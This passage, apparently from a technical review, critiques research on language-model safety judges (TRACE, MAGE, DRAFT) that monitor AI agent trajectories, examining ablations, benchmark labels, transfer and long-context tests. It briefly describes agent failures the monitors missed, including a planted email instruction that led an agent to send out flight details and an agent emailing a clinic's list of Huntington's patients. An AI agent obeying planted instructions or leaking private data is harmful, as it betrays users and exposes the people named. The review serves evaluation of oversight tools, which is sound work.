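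The fall does not show that both are necessary. The Reader was never trained on mismatched pairs, and some of the fall may come from that unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity may also explain some of the effect of the shuffle, since the vectors were always in the same order during training. And 82.48% is still far above the 58.6% for passing everything, either because the raw text is enough to support many verdicts or because the borrowed vectors carry the correct label. Swapping in vectors from records with the opposite label, as Islam and colleagues did for the learned tokens in LR-Guard, would help to separate these explanations.

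None of these controls shows that S directs the Reader to the risky passages. As evidence that it does, Hong and colleagues offer a map of the final position's attention in one unsafe trajectory. The map highlights the user's roleplay framing, permissive language in a reply and specific attack terms, which are sensible places to look. Without a matching map from a judge that has no S, we can't tell whether S caused this pattern.

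Wang, Fang and colleagues also tried putting the vectors before the trajectory, which the TRACE paper does not test. Accuracy fell substantially, and the end of the sequence was the best position. They attribute this to language models' tendency to use recent material more readily.

### The missing comparison

Hong and colleagues keep the raw trajectory because they argue that a judge reading only S would miss local evidence. They mention four ablations but discuss only two, one with random query tokens and one without the reference. Neither gives the Reader S alone, so these ablations do not directly test the claim against summarise-then-judge. Comparing TRACE with MAGE does not isolate the effect of what the judge reads, because the two systems also differ in their compressors, their training and the form of their notes.

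In DRAFT, Wang, Fang and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.2 summarise each trajectory in words before the verdict, and this did worse than compressing it into latent vectors. But the latent compressor was trained on the benchmark's labels, while the summariser was not. They also don't make clear whether the judge received the original trajectory along with the summary. If it did, the experiment compared two kinds of reference and didn't measure the value of the raw text.

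A matched experiment would train four judges from the same model on the same records:

- TRACE as it stands, with the trajectory and S.
- A Reader given S alone.
- A Reader given the trajectory alone, with as many trained parameters as TRACE, placed in the Reader.
- A Reader given the trajectory alone but with two passes over it, since TRACE also processes the text twice.

Each judge would need its own learning-rate search and several training runs. Each would also have to be trained with its own input from the start, because deleting an input after training penalises a judge for a condition that was absent from its training.

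If S alone did as well as both inputs, the raw text would be unnecessary at the verdict stage, and an operator could skip the Reader's long pass. If the trajectory alone did as well, the Compressor would waste memory. TRACE's design is justified only if using both inputs works better than using either alone. If TRACE beat the single-pass reader but not the two-pass one, the benefit would come from rereading rather than compression.

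The test sets would also have to be larger. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two judges that score around 92% takes roughly 2,900 records per judge, or fewer if both judge the same records and the analysis pairs their verdicts. R-Judge's test set has about 87 records. The records should be long, too, because S can add little to a short one and the Reader is unlikely to struggle with its raw text.

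### Other data and other labels

A judge that has learned patterns specific to one dataset may fail on another. Hong and colleagues trained TRACE and the fine-tuned judge on one benchmark and tested them on others. After training on ASSEBench, TRACE did better than the fine-tuned judge on Pre-Ex-Bench, and both did well on R-Judge, whose records resemble ASSEBench's. After training on Pre-Ex-Bench, the fine-tuned judge gave nearly every ASSEBench record the same verdict, while TRACE still worked.

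Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that TRACE learns cues that transfer. They may be right, but the frozen models' results suggest another explanation. Full fine-tuning can overwrite general skills that a judge needs on unfamiliar data, and TRACE changes far fewer parameters. A raw-only judge, which has no compressed reference, might transfer just as well if its training changed equally few parameters.

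The description of the training data also makes it somewhat unclear which results test transfer. According to the paper, ASSEBench was split 70/15/15, but training used a separate file, filtered to keep it apart from the evaluation sets. If it did, the main ASSEBench result is also a transfer test, and the 11-point lead may partly reflect how well each method generalizes to new data.

That lead also depends on the labels. Wang, Fang and colleagues doubted some of the labels in agent-safety datasets and corrected ASSEBench's with help from GPT-5.2 and human annotators. The published recalls imply that the correction raised the unsafe share of the test set from about 42% to 59%. With the corrected labels, DRAFT still beat full fine-tuning with all five models, but its lead shrank with four.

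| Model | Lead with original labels | Lead with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.4 points | 3.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Average | 9.7 points | 4.3 points |

These are DRAFT's results, and the table does not include Qwen3-8B. Still, the case for the compressed reference is strongest on ASSEBench, and more than half of the average lead disappears when the labels change.

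### Unsafe runs that TRACE passed

With Qwen3-8B, TRACE missed 19 of the 150 unsafe records in ASSEBench's test set, or about 13%. Hong and colleagues print several misses from their benchmarks, and the most troubling involve private data sent to the wrong place. In one, flight details were sent out because of an instruction in a planted email. In another, a clinic's list of Huntington's patients was emailed. In both cases, the original text available to the Reader included the source, the recipient and the user's request.

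These are short versions of the customer-file leak. Hong and colleagues conclude that judges miss such cases mainly because they lack safety knowledge that the record doesn't state, not because a long record distracts them. A judge has to know that a message in an inbox cannot authorise a transfer, or that a diagnosis needs more protection than a meeting time, and paying more attention to the relevant lines would not supply that knowledge.

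In another miss, the record may lack the evidence needed to judge the action. A user asks an agent to speed up an assembly line, and the agent raises the setting from 5 to 8. The label is "unsafe" because the change could damage equipment or injure workers. The printed record doesn't give the maximum safe speed, so neither the raw text nor a compressed version can show whether 8 is too fast.

TRACE also raised false alarms over words that sound dangerous. It flagged an agent that, at the owner's request, set up a home alarm to switch off when the owner's phone joined the Wi-Fi. It flagged another that did nothing more than read a PHP file and correctly report that the code looked like a webshell, a script that gives an intruder control of a server. The fine-tuned judge made the same two mistakes.

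Hong and colleagues suggest training future judges with explicit signals for permission checks and high-impact changes. In the planted-email case, such a signal would train the judge to check whether the user had authorised the recipient. With only the label "unsafe", the judge would have to infer the need for that check.

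## Comparing the designs on longer and longer inputs

The records in R-Judge average about 200 words, which is too short to show whether a compressed reference becomes more useful as inputs grow. Hong and colleagues therefore tested the fine-tuned raw-only judge, the note-keeping system MAGE and TRACE on longer documents, some over 8,000 words. They took the documents from LongSafety, a benchmark for chatbots that answer requests. The results are harder to interpret because LongSafety was not designed for judges.

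### How LongSafety works

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied whether chatbots that refuse harmful requests still refuse them when a long document comes with the request. Crowd workers searched the web for documents on subjects such as fraud or self-harm. For each document they wrote three instructions that might draw a harmful answer, and the researchers kept the one most likely to do so. The resulting 1,543 cases average 5,424 words of context. One case combines an article about drug dealers in suburbs and inner cities with a request for three methods of drug dealing.

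Each chatbot answers every case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. The safety rate counts only the cases in which both answers are safe:

safety rate = cases with two safe answers / all cases

Only two of the 16 chatbots, both Claude 3.5 models, scored above 55%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74.2% when it received the instructions alone and 13.4% when it also received the documents. Part of that drop comes from stricter scoring for cases with documents, since a case without a document needs only one safe answer.

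Three copies of GPT-4o mini, each with its own prompt, decide whether an answer is safe:

1. The risk analyser reads the instruction and describes what safe and unsafe answers might contain.
2. The context summariser reads the document and the instruction, and writes a short summary that includes anything related to the instruction.
3. The judge reads the risks, the summary, the instruction and the chatbot's answer, and returns a verdict.

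LongSafety's own evaluator is a summarise-then-judge design, because the judge never receives the full document. An omission from the summary can reverse the verdict. Under the judge's rules, an answer is safe if it only repeats dangerous information from the summary and unsafe if it adds to it. If the summary leaves out an attack method described in the document, a chatbot that faithfully reports the method will appear to have added it.

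Lu and colleagues tested the evaluator on 500 answers, half of them safe, which three crowd workers had labelled.

| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 92.0% |
| Risk analyser and judge, no summariser | 89.6% |
| ShieldLM-14B | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 86.0% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 83.6% |

The summary added 2.4 points, or 12 answers out of 500. Without it, the judge had no information about the document, yet it still classified about nine in ten of these answers correctly. Because the comparison is between a summary and no document, it doesn't show whether a summary is better or worse than the full text.

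### The sorted length test

Hong and colleagues copied a length test that Lu and colleagues had designed for chatbots:

1. Sample 200 cases whose documents exceed 8,000 words.
2. Cut each document into paragraphs of about 100 words.
3. Have GPT-4o mini score each paragraph for relevance to the case's safety keyword, such as "fraud".
4. Join the paragraphs in order, from most to least relevant, and stop at one of eight lengths: 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, or 8,000 and more words.
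5. Measure the safety rate at each length.

The 100-word version therefore contains only the most relevant paragraph, the 1,000-word version contains the ten most relevant, and the longest contains at least 80. Each longer version begins with all the text of the next shorter one, then adds less relevant text.

As the context grew from nothing to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76% and MAGE's from about 78% to 55%. The fine-tuned judge's rate fell below 50%. With 200 cases, TRACE's drop is about 6 cases, which could easily be due to chance. Its final lead of 21 points over MAGE is about 42 cases, too many to be due to chance.

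Hong and colleagues attribute the gap to MAGE having to select what to keep before it has processed the whole input. They describe the experiment as a stress test and say the sorted paragraphs do not represent how evidence is spread in the original documents.

The starting scores limit what we can learn from the test about how well a judge gathers evidence. At zero words, with no document to read, TRACE and MAGE already score 79% and 78%, and neither ends higher once it has the context, so the added text is mainly a distraction. In the customer-file leak, by contrast, the judge needs the earlier turns to recognise the offence, and its score should rise when it receives them. The test measures how well a judge handles extra text, which matters in practice, but a judge could do well on it without connecting two distant passages.

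### What the safety rate means for a judge

A chatbot's safety rate falls when a document makes it more willing to answer a harmful request. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o mini refused to list ways of stealing personal data through software flaws, but complied when the request came with an article on privacy in smart cities that described no such methods. A judge does not answer requests, so its safety rate must measure something else. Hong and colleagues say only that they followed the benchmark's protocol, which does not define a safety rate for judges.

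The plotted score could be unsafe recall, since the workers wrote every instruction to trigger harm. A judge that flagged everything would then score 100%, and the curves would not measure false alarms. If Hong and colleagues also kept the rule about two positions, a judge would have to be right at both positions to get a case right. A final score of 76% would then correspond to about 87% at each position, assuming independent errors.

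The score could also describe the combined safety of a chatbot and the judge guarding it. If the chatbot answers safely in 40% of cases and the judge blocks 60% of the unsafe answers, the combined safety rate is 40% + 60% × 60% = 76%, higher than the judge's 60% catch rate. If the score is a combined rate, changes in the chatbot's behaviour at longer lengths would affect the curves too.

The scores could also be accuracy against safe and unsafe labels, which is the only case where a score near 50% would resemble guessing. The ranking of the three systems is informative under any of these definitions if the same definition applies to all three, but the percentages can't be compared with the recalls and accuracies from other studies.

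### The order of the paragraphs

A running note has trouble keeping the most relevant text when that text comes first. Hong and colleagues gave MAGE a memory of 512 tokens, or about 384 words. It could hold the 300-word context word for word, but the 8,000-word context is about 21 times its capacity. If MAGE updates its note after each paragraph, a point from the first paragraph must also be kept through about 79 more updates before the verdict. If each update had a 99% chance of keeping the point, it would still be there at the end only 45% of the time.

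That limit is close to the length at which Wang and colleagues begin to penalise notes. Unlike a fixed limit, their penalty lets the manager write a longer note when the benefit of the extra detail outweighs the penalty.

The fine-tuned judge, by contrast, should have benefited from sorting, because language models generally make better use of text at the beginning or end of a long input than of text in the middle. Yet it had the lowest score of the three on the longest inputs, so the order of the paragraphs cannot easily explain TRACE's lead over it.

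Repeating the test with the paragraphs in their original order, and again with the most relevant ones last, would show how much of MAGE's fall comes from the sorting. If MAGE recovered when the relevant text came last, its problem would be failing to retain early evidence. If it did just as badly, the cause would more likely be the unfamiliar material or the judge that reads the note.

### Sparse, delayed and compositional evidence

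A separate experiment comes closer to testing whether judges can connect evidence. Hong and colleagues sampled 500 LongSafety cases, had GPT-5.2 screen them for evidence, and corrected the results by hand. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the cases into sparse, delayed and compositional groups, and a third settled disagreements. The team excluded cases that mixed these patterns. All the judges were Qwen3-8B versions from the main experiments, with no further training.

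| Judge | Sparse | Delayed | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.8% | 41.9% | 40.2% |
| AgentAuditor | 52.1% | 47.4% | 44.8% |
| Fine-tuned raw-only judge | 57.2% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| MAGE | 61.3% | 51.8% | 49.6% |
| TRACE | 70.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% |
| TRACE's lead over MAGE | 8.8 points | 19.4 points | 19.9 points |

Hong and colleagues say that larger leads over MAGE on delayed and compositional cases would support their account of early loss, while equal leads, or a lead mainly on sparse cases, would count against it. The results fit their account. The few decisive passages in a sparse case often look dangerous on their own, so there is reason to record them in the notes. An early permission or one harmless half of a combination does not look dangerous when it appears, so it may be left out of the notes and be unavailable when it matters.

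Part of MAGE's decline probably has another cause, because the fine-tuned judge, which keeps no notes, also did worse on these cases. MAGE scored 9.5 points lower on delayed cases than on sparse ones, while the fine-tuned judge scored 3.1 points lower. From sparse to compositional cases, MAGE dropped 11.7 points and the fine-tuned judge dropped 5.7. If the fine-tuned judge's drops show how much harder the cases are, early loss could account for the remaining 6 points or so of MAGE's drop in each comparison.

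The comparison judges also did very badly. The published accuracy, F1 and recall figures imply that roughly half of the cases are unsafe, so a judge that passed everything would be about 50% accurate. On compositional cases, MAGE could not tell unsafe cases from safe ones: it flagged 33% of the unsafe cases and, calculating from the same figures, about 34% of the safe ones. TRACE flagged 61% of the unsafe cases and about 23% of the safe ones, which is clearly better than guessing but still leaves many misses and false alarms.

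Some of these failures may come from the change of material. Hong and colleagues trained the judges on agent records, while LongSafety consists of web documents with a single instruction. Full fine-tuning had already transferred poorly between agent benchmarks. The definition of delayed evidence also fits LongSafety badly, since it requires a gap of at least four turns and LongSafety cases have none. In their case studies, Hong and colleagues treat each 100-word paragraph as a unit, so a "delay" may be only a few hundred words within one article.

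The published margins of error look too small. For TRACE they are 2.7 to 3.0 points. A 95% interval that narrow would need about 900 to 1,100 cases in each group, but the whole pool has only 500. Hong and colleagues don't give the group sizes. If the groups were equal, each would have at most 167 cases, and the margin would be about 7 points. TRACE's leads of 19 and 20 points would still be convincing, but the 11-point difference between its leads on sparse and delayed cases would have a margin of about 14 points if the judges' errors were unrelated. The claim that TRACE helps more with delayed evidence is therefore weaker than the claim that it helps at all.

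The labels are also in doubt. Hong and colleagues say they used LongSafety's official labels, but Lu and colleagues describe safe and unsafe labels for chatbots' answers, not for documents or instructions. It is unclear which answers, if any, the judges received. TRACE's scores imply that 45% of the cases are unsafe, while the untrained model's scores imply 49% to 51%. Rounding can't explain that difference if both judged the same cases.

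Hong and colleagues list three caveats. The cases come only from LongSafety, so the gains may not carry over to ASSEBench or Pre-Ex-Bench. People sorted the cases into groups, and the grouping of borderline cases remains uncertain despite cross-checking. The experiment also used a single underlying model, and smaller or specialised models might give a different pattern.

### Length in agent runs

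An 8,000-word document is about 10,700 tokens. The customer-file run is 17 times as long, and coding agents' logs can exceed 500,000 tokens, nearly 50 times the document's length. Evidence from real agent runs is therefore important, but most tests use short runs too.

Wang and colleagues grouped their attacks by number of turns. Without a defence, attack success rose from 89.7% for attacks of one or two turns to 100% for those of five or more. With ShadowMem, it stayed between 4.6% and 10.0%, and was 7.1% in the longest group (6 to 24 turns). MAGE is the same system, but its performance fell steeply on LongSafety. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, the system judged pending actions from the kind of task it had been trained on, and its note was updated far fewer times than on LongSafety.

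*StepShield* (2026) reports that a raw-only language-model judge scored 0.71 for timely detection of misbehaving agents on runs of 3 to 8 steps, but 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. A static analyser's score fell from 0.34 to 0.18, a larger relative drop. A static analyser has no attention to dilute, so the longer runs were probably harder for other reasons as well.

A second experiment in *StepShield* varied how many earlier steps the judge could read. The judge scored 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 with the five before it, and 0.55 with the entire history. Reading the entire history also raised the time per check from 510 to 850 milliseconds. *StepShield* attributes the lower score with the entire history to irrelevant early steps. A five-step window may be the best choice on average for runs this short, but at turn 180 of the customer-file leak it would exclude both turn 12 and turn 90.

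The table lists the input lengths at which researchers have measured each design. Only the three rows from the sorted LongSafety test are directly comparable, because those systems judged the same cases. The other studies differ in their material, measures or both. None of them tests a dual-input judge on logs of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

| Design and study | Lengths measured | Result | Comparable with TRACE's row? |
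|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-input: TRACE, Hong and colleagues | 0 to 8,000+ words | Safety rate from about 79% to 76% | – |
| Summarise-then-judge: MAGE, Hong and colleagues | 0 to 8,000+ words | Safety rate from about 78% to 55% | Yes |
| Raw-only: fine-tuned judge, Hong and colleagues | 0 to 8,000+ words | Safety rate below 50% at the end | Yes |
| Summarise-then-judge: ShadowMem, Wang and colleagues | 1 to 24 attack turns | Attack success between 4.6% and 10.0% throughout | No: live blocking of actions |
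| Summarise-then-judge: LongSafety's evaluator, Lu and colleagues | 5,424 words on average | 92% accuracy, with no breakdown by length | No: judges chatbots' answers |
| Raw-only: 15 classifier configurations, Chen and colleagues | 256 to 32,768 words | Unsafe recall down by 50 points on average | No: one unsafe passage in filler |
| Raw-only: language-model judge, *StepShield* | 3 to 20 steps | Timely-detection score from 0.71 to 0.47 | No: scores timing |
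| Raw record with a real second run and a rule, Xu | 2 to 64 turns | Two of seven models lost up to 39 points, five held steady or improved | No: the second run adds evidence |
| Raw-only: large general models, Martin and Roger | Up to 800,000 tokens and more | Subtle dangerous actions missed 2 to 30 times more often | No: different models and coding logs |
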